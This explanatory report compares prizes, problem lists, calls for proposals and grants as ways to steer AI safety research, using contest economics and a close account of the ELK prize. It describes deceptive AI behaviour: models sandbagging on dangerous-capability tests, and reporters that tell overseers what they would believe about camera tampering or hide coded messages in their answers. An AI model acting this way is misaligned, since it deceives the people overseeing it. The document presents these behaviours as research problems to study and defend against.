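# Prizes, open-problem lists and requests for proposals as tools for directing AI safety research

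## How can a funder steer researchers toward a particular problem?

Directed funding is money or recognition offered for work on a problem the funder has named in advance. A funder of AI safety research can promise a prize for a solution, publish a list of open problems, or request proposals from researchers. The usual alternative is to fund an organisation and let its staff decide what to study.

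Technical AI safety is scientific and engineering research on preventing harm from AI systems. A large part of it is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also counts keeping AI under human oversight and control as part of alignment. AI companies do some technical safety research themselves, and philanthropists pay for much of the rest. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), whose figures are often best guesses, lists Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) as the largest donor in 2025, with about $409 million against $60 million for the next largest. Governments and AI companies also contribute funding. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, a research fund that has reached £27 million, and OpenAI reported in *Advancing independent research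 on AI alignment* that it had contributed $7.5 million.

### The tools

A funder awards a prize after the work is done, to the entries that best meet published criteria. In the best-known case in alignment, the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, offered $5,000 to $50,000 in 2022 for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ELK is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. The center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* gives the rules.

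A retroactive prize rewards work completed before the funder announced the prize. When the Alignment Research Center opened the ELK contest, it also gave four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had already made. More recently, the Corrigibility Research Fund was set up to support work on AI systems that leave humans able to correct them. Its manager, Max Harms, planned to award at least $100,000 in prizes for research done during 2026 (*Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, 2026). Researchers don't have to apply, because Harms reads the forums and preprint sites where such work appears and picks what he thinks deserves money.

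An open-problem list is a published set of unsolved questions meant to attract researchers, with or without money attached.

A request for proposals, or call, is a funder's public invitation to submit plans for work on named topics. The funder pays before the work is done. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 research areas that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. Open Philanthropy asked applicants to start with a 300-word expression of interest. It aimed to reply within two weeks, invite the stronger applicants to write a full proposal, and decide within about two months.

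A fast grant has a short application and a decision within days or weeks. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, gives up to $20,000 based on a form that takes about 15 minutes. According to Manifund, BlueDot decides in five days on average. Its fast grants barely direct research, because it will consider any project in AI safety or biosecurity. A funder can use fast grants to direct research by offering them for one named problem.

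General support is money an organisation can spend as it judges best. BlueDot has also received $25.6 million in general support over three years from Coefficient Giving.

### What each tool demands of the two sides

| Tool | Who bears the risk of failure | When the money arrives | How precisely the funder must state the problem | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | The researcher | After the work | Precisely enough that entrants know what wins | A panel, the funder's staff or an automatic test |
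| Retroactive prize | The researcher, who had no promise of payment | After the work, sometimes long after | Hardly at all | Whoever picks the winners for the funder |
| Open-problem list | The researcher, or whoever pays the researcher's salary | Never, unless a grant or prize comes with the list | Well enough for a stranger to begin | Readers and peer reviewers, later |
| Request for proposals | The funder | Before the work | By topic; applicants supply the plan | Staff or outside reviewers, who compare plans |
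| Fast grant | The funder, for a small sum | Before the work, within days or weeks | Loosely | One or a few grantmakers |
| General support | The funder | Before the work, often for years | Not at all | The funder judges the organisation, whose leaders judge the projects |

Harms gives several reasons for leaning on prizes: the judge can see the finished work, researchers skip the application, good work gets public honour, and in some cases a prize buys more research per dollar than a grant. The saving has a source, though. A prize is cheap per hour of research because most of the people putting in hours go home without payment, and only people who can afford that will enter. (How far this trade pays off is a question on which economists have models and data.)

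Precise criteria for winning a prize are harder to write for alignment than for engineering. In 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities looked at whether somebody should offer an alignment prize of tens of millions of dollars or more. The author spent about 16 hours on it and called the result very preliminary, but seems right that successful prizes have often set engineering problems with a clear finishing line, and that outsiders have little reason to spend months on a contest decided by whether five alignment researchers like the answer. The Alignment Research Center partly addressed this problem by listing the known ways in which proposals fail and paying for any proposal that avoided them all. It still kept the final decision to itself and told entrants that the rules were not fully precise.

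Judging arrangements vary a good deal. In 2023 ALTER, a research organisation, offered $50,000 for a contribution to one mathematical approach to alignment. Four judges each scored the finalists from 0 to 4, and ALTER would withhold the main prize if no finalist scored at least 12 out of 16. Harms, by contrast, manages his grant fund alone, and wrote in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* that he had never made grants before.

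### One problem, six ways

A hypothetical funder worries that AI models might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous skills to look harmless, which researchers call sandbagging. The funder wants a way to detect this. A university researcher has an idea for one, but has spent three years working on something else.

To offer a prize, the funder has to decide what counts as a detector. It might build twenty models, train some of them to hold back, keep the labels secret, and promise $100,000 to the first team whose program sorts at least eighteen correctly. Setting this up could take months. A researcher would then give up half a year of evenings and whatever computing she can borrow. She gets no money if her idea fails or another team finishes first. The funder would owe the prize even if the winning program had only picked up some quirk in how the funder trained those twenty models,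 and was useless on a model that learned to hold back by itself.

A funder can announce a retroactive prize in a sentence or two, for example by saying that it will reward good work on sandbagging each December. The researcher must finish and publish the work first, with no guaranteed payment, and probably gets nothing if the idea fails. An award that comes as a complete surprise cannot have caused the work it rewards, so it steers research only by leading other people to expect similar awards. Harms seems to have recognized this, since he intends to let future prizes cover work from earlier years if his fund survives.

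An open-problem list might include a one-page entry on sandbagging that explains what it is, what others have tried, and what a first experiment would look like. A researcher who takes up the problem looks for money elsewhere, and the funder may never learn of her attempt if it fails.

In a request for proposals, the funder describes the problem and sets a budget and a deadline. The researcher submits a 300-word outline, then a full plan with costs. If the funder approves the plan, she gets a salary and computing resources before she has a result. If the idea fails, she keeps the salary and the funder has paid for a negative result, which has some value if she writes it up. Unsuccessful applicants lose only the time they spent applying.

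A fast grant suits an earlier stage of research. For example, a funder might post a short application form that mentions sandbagging. A researcher could then request $8,000 of computing to try her idea on a single model and hear back within a week. If the trial fails, both sides lose little.

With general support, the funder gives a research organisation $3 million for two years without writing anything about sandbagging, perhaps because the director has talked about the problem. The researcher has to get a job there, but her pay then doesn't depend on this one idea, and if it fails, she starts on another. However, the director may decide in the second month that something else matters more than sandbagging, and the funder has agreed in advance to accept that.

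### Where the categories run together

Few programmes fit a single row of the table. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call covered general support for existing research organisations and money to start new ones, though it set a higher bar for these. In September 2026 its successor, Coefficient Giving, issued *Project Tailwind*, a call addressed entirely to people who might found AI safety organisations. Awards can range from $200,000 to more than $200 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The call comes with a list of projects that the funder's staff want to see, so the funder is using a problem list to recruit founders.

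A funder can also combine a list of problems with a call for proposals. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines described research directions it found promising and offered up to $50,000 in credits for its own model-training service to people who wanted to pursue them or other safety research.

A funder can also use a prize to find people to hire. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that the contest existed mostly to find potential recruits for the Alignment Research Center. ALTER's organiser also called hiring the foremost reason for its prize. Such a contest may give its sponsor what it wanted by leading to good hires, even if nobody solves the problem.

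### Are problems scarce, or places to work on them?

The choice of tool depends on what the field lacks, and people disagree about that. One view is that it lacks well-specified problems. Karnofsky argued in 2022 that plenty of money and talent was looking for a way to help, and that the obstacle was how little anyone knew about what kind of well-scoped research would do so. A Rethink Priorities author writing about prize design similarly thought the main obstacle to a billion-dollar prize was the lack of a question worth a billion dollars. If this view is right, a funder who describes a problem well can expect capable people to take it up.

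The other view is that the field lacks institutions able to employ people. Marius Hobbhahn, who had just founded the research organisation Apollo Research, argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that two to twenty times as many people could contribute as there were jobs for them. He acknowledged that he had no solid method for the estimate and that his position made him biased. He also argued that independent research suits few people, because almost anyone with a family or an existing career is unwilling to take the risk. That objection applies at least as strongly to working for a prize. Hobbhahn also responded to the objection that the field needs great research agendas more than it needs organisations. He wrote that a new team can spend a year replicating and extending other people's work, and that its own agenda will grow out of that.

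Coefficient Giving has since moved toward building institutions, for a somewhat different reason. In its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a staff member reported that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. The organisation therefore sometimes designs a project itself and looks for someone to lead it. Many of its examples are policy or security projects, so they are weaker evidence about research. In September 2026, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* described a field with more promising projects than people to work on them. This seems to contradict the surplus of people Hobbhahn described, but both could be true if many people are ready to join a team and few are able to lead one. Funding also grew quickly in the three years between the two accounts, which may also explain the difference.

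A funder who pays for an organisation gives up some of the control that a prize or request for proposals would keep. The essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) argued for new organisations, and one commenter objected that it is very difficult to keep other people working on the right problem, because they switch to an easier one that turns out to be useless.

The disagreement affects how to interpret a contest's results. If the field lacks well-specified problems, a clear question with modest funding should attract good work from people who already have jobs. If it lacks employers, the same question should attract part-time work that stops when the contest closes.

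### What to ask of each programme

It is easiest to find out how much work a programme drew, because funders like to publish this. *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* reports more than 100 applications, requests for around $2.5 million, and eight grants worth $132,000. Those numbers show that many people wanted money for corrigibility research, but they don't measure the quality of the applications.

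Harms thought many more of his applicants deserved funding, which is some evidence of the quality of the work, but it is one judge's opinion of plans. Evidence of results has to come from the finished research and what other researchers did with it. For a grant, that evidence can take a year or more to appear.

A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and it depends heavily on who takes part. Marie Buhl, a colleague of the Rethink Priorities author, pointed out that a large alignment prize would have to attract people from outside the field, since otherwise it would only move existing alignment researchers from one problem to another. She also doubted that money would attract the best outsiders, who tend to be well paid already and would give up a lot of time, skill and reputation by moving to a new problem. Moving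 existing researchers can still be useful, since steering is the purpose of directed funding, but its value is that of the new work minus that of the work they dropped, which a funder seldom hears about.

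## When should prizes and calls work, according to economics and other sciences?

### The decision to enter

Buhl's doubt that money would attract the best outsiders is a claim about costs and benefits, and economists have a simple way to write it down. Let p be a researcher's chance of winning, V the prize, b whatever she gains by taking part even if she loses (skills, contacts, reputation, enjoyment), and c the cost of entering, including any paid work she gives up. She enters if

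pV + b > c

Suppose competing for the $100,000 sandbagging prize would cost her $15,000 in evening work and rented computing. Against nine equal rivals she has one chance in ten, so the prize is worth $10,000 to her on average, and she enters only if she values the learning and reputation at more than $5,000. If she dislikes risk, she will want more than that. Five prizes of $20,000 would be worth the same to her on average, with less risk.

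The condition also applies to calls for proposals, but applying takes days of writing rather than months of research. A researcher who wins a $100,000 grant must then do the work, so the grant is worth only what she gains over whatever she would have done instead. That gain can be small or negative if the topic is far from her own.

### How rivals affect effort

A researcher's chance of winning depends on how many others enter and how hard they work. In the standard economic model, which Corchón (2007) surveys in *The theory of contests*, each entrant's chance equals her share of everyone's effort. If she does $20,000 worth of work and her rivals together do $80,000 worth, she wins one time in five. Spending e against rivals who spend R in total, she can expect a profit of

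V × e/(e + R) − e

She should keep adding effort until another dollar of work brings in exactly one more dollar of expected winnings, which happens when VR/(e + R)² = 1. If n entrants are equally able and value the prize equally, R is (n − 1)e, and each of them spends V(n − 1)/n². For a prize of $100,000:

| Entrants | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
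| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 5 | $16,000 | $80,000 | $4,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $1,000 |
| 20 | $4,750 | $95,000 | $250 |

Going from two entrants to ten raises total effort from $50,000 to $90,000 but cuts each person's effort from $25,000 to $9,000. That is fine if the funder wants many people to think about a problem for a while. But if a good answer takes one person four months, ten people who each stop after six weeks may produce ten unfinished answers.

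Each entrant's profit, shown in the profit column and equal to V/n², also limits how many people will enter. If entrants must first spend $4,000 worth of time reading the background and learning the tools, five would just break even and a sixth would lose money. To attract ten, the funder could raise the prize to $400,000. Explaining the problem well enough to cut the cost of getting started to $1,000 would also attract ten, although each would work less hard than for the larger prize. This is a good reason to spend money on clear problem statements, starter code and data before adding to the prize.

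Real entrants aren't equal. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the general version of the model, in which the reward can include money, skills or reputation, and people who value it too little put in no effort. If two entrants value winning at $100,000, a third who values it at less than $50,000 does nothing. If ten entrants value it at $100,000, the threshold for an eleventh is $90,000. Someone who needs twice as much work to make the same progress behaves like someone who values the prize half as much, so in a crowded contest even a slightly slower outsider has no reason to try. The result assumes that people know how they compare with their rivals. In a new field they often don't, which probably helps the funder.

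In this model, entrants never spend more in total than the prize is worth to them. Yet 26 teams together spent more than $100 million competing for the $10 million X Prize for suborbital spaceflight. They must have expected to gain something besides the cash, or overestimated their chances, or both.

### Why a crowd can still help

A funder with one problem to solve usually cares about the best entry, not the average one. Suppose each entry's quality is drawn independently and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that all n entries fall below some level x is xⁿ, so the expected quality of the best entry is n/(n + 1). That is 0.50 with one entry, 0.67 with two, 0.91 with ten and 0.95 with twenty.

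So extra entrants reduce effort and improve the odds of a lucky hit. Which of these matters more depends on how much luck there is. Say that each $1,000 of effort adds one point to an entry's quality, and that the choice of approach adds anything from 0 to s points at random. Moving from two entrants to ten loses 16 points of effort and gains about 0.24s points of luck, so the larger contest does better if s is above 66. On a routine problem where s is 20, the best of two entries averages 38 points and the best of ten averages 27. On a wide-open problem where s is 200, the averages are 158 and 191. (This takes effort from one model and luck from another, so it shows the direction of the effect and not its size. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, combined the two properly and argued that either open or restricted entry can be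 better, depending on the case.)

The gain from luck also requires entrants to try different things. If ten people pursue only three distinct ideas, the funder has closer to three draws than ten, and the expected best of three draws is 0.75.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested both effects on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to write algorithms. Each contest gave hundreds of programmers the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them, and an automatic test suite scored their code. TopCoder divided the programmers into "rooms" of at most 20, and they competed for rank within their room. Some people signed up but didn't appear, so rooms working on the same problem varied in size, mostly between 15 and 20, for reasons unrelated to the problem. The data cover 645 problems and 9,661 room-and-problem pairs,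 and the analysis adjusts for the skill of the people in each room.

Each additional rival lowered a room's average score, typically about 283 points, by 4.63 points. The top score fell by only 0.88 points, which was not statistically significant. The effect on the top score depended on the type of problem. About half the problems belonged to a single domain, such as sorting or simple maths, and had a standard solution method. On these, each extra rival lowered the top score by 5.46 points. On problems that combined several domains, where it was harder to know which approach would work, each extra rival raised the top score by about 2.2 points.

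This is good evidence that both effects exist and that which one dominates depends on uncertainty. It is weaker evidence about how large a research contest should be, because the rooms differed in size by only a few people, the work lasted just over an hour, and everyone in the data had already decided to take part.

Contests that reward the first solution, rather than the best one by a deadline, also encourage rushed work. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* models scientists who choose how long to develop a project while rivals may publish before them. In the model, the most promising projects attract the most entrants, so scientists rush those projects most and do them worst.

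### A century of prizes for farm machinery

TopCoder's programmers worked on problems designed to be solvable in an evening. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied inventors who spent their own money over months or years. The Royal Agricultural Society of England held annual competitions for farm machinery and announced the categories and prizes a year ahead. Between 1839 and 1939 it received 15,032 entries and made 1,986 awards.

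Doubling the cash on offer in a category brought in 7% more entrants, while offering a gold medal brought in 53% more. The medal estimate is weaker in some analyses that also account for cash, because the society tended to offer gold medals and large sums together. The number of cash prizes mattered more than their size, which makes sense because a prize averaged only about a third of the sale price of one winning machine. Inventors wanted the society's approval because they could advertise it to farmers.

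Brunt and colleagues counted patents to see whether prizes produced inventions as well as entries. They found no detectable effect over the whole century, but they did find one for 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its categories on a fixed three-year cycle. Those years are the best test because the society couldn't choose fields that were already advancing, and inventors had longer to prepare. Doubling the cash prize raised patenting in a category by less than 1%, and a gold medal raised it by 12 to 16%. These estimates rest on only 17 years, though, and the society announced only 16 gold medals in the whole century. Some of the extra patents might also have covered existing ideas that inventors wanted to protect before showing them in public.

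They then asked whether inventors had merely switched from other kinds of machine. Individual inventors were no more likely to switch category when a prize was offered, and the 2011 paper concluded that switching couldn't explain the increase. The abstract of the 2012 version is more cautious and allows that switching explains part of it. A funder who wants to steer a field might be happy with some switching, but it would be wrong to count all the extra patents as extra invention.

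The society also judged entries carefully, which was expensive. It tested reapers on working farms at harvest time and measured how much force it took to pull each plough. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough, and the following year they gave it to an improved model. By one estimate the trials cost £2,000 a year in the late 1870s. The society made five to ten awards a year, with an average prize of around £50, so the trials probably cost several times as much as the prizes.

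### The price of applying

Entrants in a prize contest compete by doing research, some of which may be useful even if it doesn't win. In a call for proposals, applicants compete by writing proposals, which the funder doesn't want for their own sake. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, used contest theory to study how much science is lost to proposal writing. They cite a survey of leading US universities in which academics spent 19% of their research time preparing proposals.

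In Gross and Bergstrom's model, applicants keep improving a proposal as long as the better odds are worth the time. When the funder supports fewer projects, the weakest winner has a better idea and more to gain, and everyone who hopes to win has to match the effort that applicant would make. The time lost per funded project therefore rises faster than the value of the projects. With few awards, the lost work can be worth about as much as the research the grants fund. If scientists also want grants for prestige or promotion, the programme can do more harm than good. The numerical examples are illustrative and not fitted to data, so they don't show how often this happens.

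The Corrigibility Research Fund made eight grants from more than 100 applications, a success rate in the range where the problem of wasted effort should be worst. Short forms can help, since a 300-word expression of interest limits how much time applicants can lose before being rejected. Gross and Bergstrom suggest drawing lots among the proposals that are good enough, or funding researchers for past success. Funding past success would save a lot of writing, but it would do little for newcomers, whom a funder trying to expand a small field may most want to support.

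### The price of changing topic

Researchers may ignore a generous call because they work on a different topic. Their switching cost is the time, skill and reputation they would give up by moving. The best measurement of this cost comes from Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), which studies calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Most NIH grants fund projects that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also sets aside money for topics it names, usually $2 million to $3 million per call.

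Myers used a text-matching algorithm to score how closely each scientist's earlier publications resembled each call, then looked at who applied. If scientists whose interests are far from a call's topic apply only when a lot of money is available, he can infer how much money it takes to make up for the distance. His model also accounts for how many rivals each scientist could expect.

Moving a scientist by one standard deviation on the similarity scale was expensive. It took a fourfold increase in expected funding, which was about $1 million more a year according to the abstract of an earlier draft that the blog Marginal Revolution posted in 2018. One standard deviation is a small change in topic. In an example from the online appendix, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and an average one would be a DNA vaccine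 for a relative of HIV, also in monkeys. The virologist would need a fourfold increase in expected funding for the average project to be indifferent between the two.

Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, which is more than the whole budget of a typical call. He also noted that changes of this size are common, so scientists presumably make most of them for reasons other than money.

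Similarity to the topic mattered much more than money in deciding who applied. The American Economic Association's summary, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), put the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity at roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. So a call mostly attracts people who already work on something close to its topic.

That doesn't necessarily make it a failure. To measure the effect of the funding, Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. He also found that the scientists who pursued these grants tended to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost of targeted research. NIH staff told him they used calls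 to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants. If scientists had been avoiding those areas for good reasons, the estimate may somewhat overstate the cost of getting scientists to change topics in general, though AI safety funders also tend to choose neglected topics.

Newer work suggests that changing subjects harms the research as well as the researcher. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers and inventors had moved from their previous work. The further they moved, the less impact the new work had, and the decline was steep in nearly every field. Some of this could reflect who chooses to move, or how slowly readers notice a newcomer. Still, a funder who pays an expert in one subject to work on another should expect less expert work at first.

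### Which tool suits which problem

People take up a problem from an unfunded list only if they gain more from working on it than they give up. That can be true of a student who needs a thesis topic, or a researcher whose field already publishes that kind of work. A prize can make up for greater expense and effort, but only for people who can wait to be paid, and only if judges can recognise a winner. If the work requires more money or time than anyone would sensibly risk, the funder has to pay in advance, and a call for proposals is the natural way to do so if enough capable people already work on related problems. If a problem is hard to enter and nobody works on anything related, all of these tools are likely to disappoint unless the funder is prepared to pay for years of retraining or to recruit people early in their careers, before they have much to give up.

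AI safety problems usually have many possible approaches, which favours open entry. They resemble TopCoder's multi-domain problems more than its routine ones, because even specialists disagree about what will work. Open entry helps less if entrants try similar approaches, which they may do because many of them read the same papers and forums. A funder can help by publishing ideas that have already failed, as the Alignment Research Center did for eliciting latent knowledge.

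A much bigger difference from TopCoder is that results in AI safety are harder to check. An algorithm that passes hundreds of test cases is very probably correct, but the winning sandbagging detector could pass its test and still be useless in practice, and there may be no test at all for a conceptual proposal. This reduces the benefit of attracting many entrants. If judging errors vary as much as the true quality of the entries, and both follow bell curves, the winning entry will on average be only about 70% as far above the average entry as the best one is. The loss is greater if entrants also try to please the judges or exploit the test. Prizes therefore make most sense for narrower problems where a test measures something close to what the funder wants, such as finding an error in a proof or breaking a defence that its designers believe to be secure.

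Theoretical AI safety work needs little beyond time and background reading, so people anywhere can respond to a prize or an open-problem list. Experiments on large models need computing and sometimes privileged access. Few people will pay for these with only a one-in-ten chance of being repaid, so a call for proposals, or a prize that comes with free computing, suits experimental work better.

Switching research topics is probably easier in AI safety than in biomedicine. Single pieces of biomedical laboratory equipment often cost more than $100,000, and a virologist can't do much with a neuroscientist's equipment. A machine learning researcher who turns to safety can often keep the same computers, code and methods. Moving from ordinary work on model reliability to detecting sandbagging may be easy, but moving from there to abstract theories of agency is much harder. Nobody seems to have measured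 how hard these moves are, as Myers did for biomedicine. The high pay that Buhl mentioned makes switching harder, at least when it means leaving a job. The NIH effect faded after four or five years, but this may matter less in AI safety, where models change so quickly that a funder might be content with two or three years of attention to a problem.

AI safety contests differ from the farm machinery contests in what a winner can do with the result. An inventor with a gold medal could sell ploughs for years. There is not much of a market for alignment proposals, so the cash has to cover more of the cost of the work, unless winning leads to something else of value. It did on TopCoder, where only about a third of these contests paid any cash, but companies including Google and Microsoft encouraged some job applicants to earn a rating. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is being hired by the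 contest's sponsor. For strong entrants to the Alignment Research Center's and ALTER's contests, the chance of a job may have been worth more than the prize.

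## What did the eliciting latent knowledge prize ask for, and what did it get?

The Alignment Research Center ran its ELK contest in January and February 2022, when it had two researchers, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. A few weeks earlier, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had explained the problem through a story about a guarded diamond. Entrants had to find a solution that would work in that story.

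### The diamond and the camera

A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond from thieves. It has so many sensors and devices that no person could operate them all, so an AI system does. The system uses a *predictor*, a neural network that predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. The system runs many action sequences through the predictor, scores the predicted videos by how good they would look to a person, and carries out the sequence with the best score.

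Some sequences look good only because the video is misleading. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake, or the AI's own actions might leave the camera showing an old recording. The predicted video would still appear to show the diamond on its pedestal, and a person would approve. But the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations, or it couldn't have predicted what a tampered camera would show. ELK is meant to extract this latent knowledge.

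Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would keep working even if the AI could fool every camera. They proposed adding a *reporter* to the network, a second output that shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering would be obvious.

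Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

| What happens to the diamond | What the camera shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
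| Stays in place | A diamond | It is there | It is there |
| Stolen in plain view | An empty pedestal | It is gone | It is gone |
| Stolen behind a faked video | A diamond | It is gone | It is there |

The training data contains only the first two kinds of case, so the honest reporter fits it no better than the human simulator. If people are fooled into mislabelling even a few examples, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces their mistakes.

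Better data doesn't solve this. Suppose a person secretly plans the tampering and then labels the result, so the label is right even when an observer would be fooled. A dishonest reporter could still get a perfect score by simulating a very thorough person who checks for every trick a human might think of. It would give wrong answers only about tricks that no human understands, which are the ones a highly capable AI might use.

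### A strategy that fails

Christiano and colleagues treated the research as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder then tries another approach.

One of the builder's moves is to penalise complexity. Training would minimise

errors on the questions + λ × complexity of the reporter

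where λ is a number that sets how much complexity counts. The two reporters make the same errors, so the simpler one wins. At first sight that is the direct translator, because it only has to know where the predictor stores facts about the diamond, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world. Say that the translator takes 1 million parameters and the simulator 10 million. Training would then choose the translator.

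The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. The simulator still needs 10 million parameters, because its size depends on people, who haven't changed, but the translator has to grow. If the predictor represents the room as individual atoms, the translator must work out which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. A predictor that used the fields of fundamental physics would require another layer of translation. At some point the translator needs more than 10 million parameters, and the same penalty selects the dishonest reporter.

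Christiano and colleagues admitted that this example wasn't particularly realistic, but their rules didn't require it to be. A strategy failed if the breaker could describe any coherent case in which it would go wrong. They gave two reasons for being so strict. A method that works on today's models might break down soon after AI systems become able to outsmart people, leaving little time to find another. Working on paper with simple worst cases is also much quicker than waiting for experiments.

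### What an entry had to do

The contest invited people to make the builder's next move. The Alignment Research Center listed nine awkward features the world might have. For example, the predictor might work out what people will believe before it works out what is true, or successful tampering might never leave a trace. Entrants had to handle all nine or argue that some were impossible or inconsistent with one another.

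Any strategy that forced the breaker to assume something new would earn $5,000. The center offered the top prize of $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered that either seemed promising enough or could be broken only with a new idea. It offered sums in between for promising ideas it had already considered, and for entries that supplied new counterexamples or clarified the problem.

The center said that a major purpose of the contest was to support people in understanding the problem well enough to start contributing, which helps explain why it would pay for ideas it already had. Someone who independently reached an idea that had taken the center months would have shown that level of understanding.

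Entrants could email an outline and, if the center had time, get a reply ranging from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify". They could also ask questions in public, however basic. This let people learn more about their chance of winning before doing most of the work. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) mentions two further rewards for winners: a free trip to California to meet one another and a chance of a job at the center.

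The contest could get harder as it went on. If several people submitted similar ideas, the center might publish the idea with a counterexample that later entries would have to address. It had already done this with the four proposals that won retroactive prizes of $1,000 to $5,000.

Those prizes may have encouraged further work. In a reply to the Alignment Research Center's announcement, one recipient, who had joined the forum about a month before, said the award made them want to try harder at ELK. David Dalrymple, who received $5,000, estimated that without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, he would have been about half as likely to have his idea. He suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money, and Viteri later won $10,000 in the contest itself.

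### What the center received

The center judged the entries in two batches. The first closed on January 14 with 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, and the center awarded them $70,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Sam Marks won the largest award, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but couldn't take the money because he sat on the center's board.

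The Alignment Research Center had received 197 proposals by the mid-February deadline, most of them in the second batch. Its *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000.

The center awarded the 32 prizes for proposals that the known counterexamples didn't defeat, not for solutions to ELK. Along with the results, it published new counterexamples that did defeat them. It also warned against reading much into a failure to win, because it had made many fuzzy judgment calls, had shifted its standards slightly between the two batches, and didn't have time to correct mistakes.

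The results sorted about 90% of the submissions into families, roughly seventeen in all. The center credited particular people for six of the families that earned prizes. (Some names appear in more than one family, and Karnofsky's entries are included.)

| Strategy | Why it might favour honesty | How it could fail | Entries credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that are useful to another AI | Honest answers carry information from the predictor | The reporter hides a code in false answers | 16 |
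| Limit which parts of the predictor the reporter can read | Honest answers depend on different parts of the calculation | Working out what people will believe may take fewer parts | 6 |
| Train a series of reporters for stronger and stronger predictors | Staying honest should take only small updates | The predictor acquires a new way of representing the world, so honesty takes a large update | 3 |
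| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The compressed version may not contain enough to reconstruct the video | The compressor simulates the human and stores the result | 2 |
| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | Beliefs can flip when the world has barely changed | The predictor's own representation may be full of jumps | 1 |
| Use the reporter to alter the predictor's state, then check the consequences | Only an honest reporter should give a sensible account of what follows | The reporter reads the alteration as a coded instruction about which story to tell | 1 |

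In the most popular family of proposals, a second AI has to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. A human simulator should be little help, because its answers convey only what a person would believe. However, a dishonest reporter could learn to send the second AI a message through its choice of words, using "yes" for one thing and "yes, it is" for another. The center thought such channels would almost always exist, so a proposal that failed this way earned only a $1,000 honourable mention rather than a prize of $5,000 or more.

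Better versions of the idea restricted the reporter to a small set of answers and checked those answers against one another. To cheat, the reporter would have to invent a consistent false world and hide its message in details that nobody could check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A practical system could avoid questions about the moon, but any case of possible tampering would leave plenty of other details that nobody could check. The center couldn't be sure that a reporter could cheat this way. It considered this a substantial extra assumption in the breaker's case and paid full prizes.

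Marks is the only person credited with the strategy of penalising sudden changes. For example, a thief might put a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond in its place. Putting up the screen takes one second on the first attempt, and the time halves with each further attempt. By the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record it going up. The diamond's fate is the same in attempts nine and ten, so an honest reporter gives nearly the same answers about both, while a human simulator suddenly switches from "gone" to "there". Training could penalise this switch by comparing cases in which the predictor's internal state is almost the same.

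The predictor's internal state may not change smoothly when the world does. If it stores facts as something like sentences, adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. An honest reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly, which would incur the penalty.

The center may have found the compression strategy the hardest proposal to rebut. It replied with a compressor that simulates a person's beliefs about every possible world and stores them as efficiently as possible. But it admitted that this might be computationally infeasible, and that the proposal seemed to make it harder for a bad reporter to succeed.

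### How much of this was new?

The center said that the number and quality of entries had surprised it, and that several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. It also said that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much they would converge. It didn't say which ideas were new, and it left entrants to publish their own proposals, so it is hard for an outsider to judge how far the contest advanced the research.

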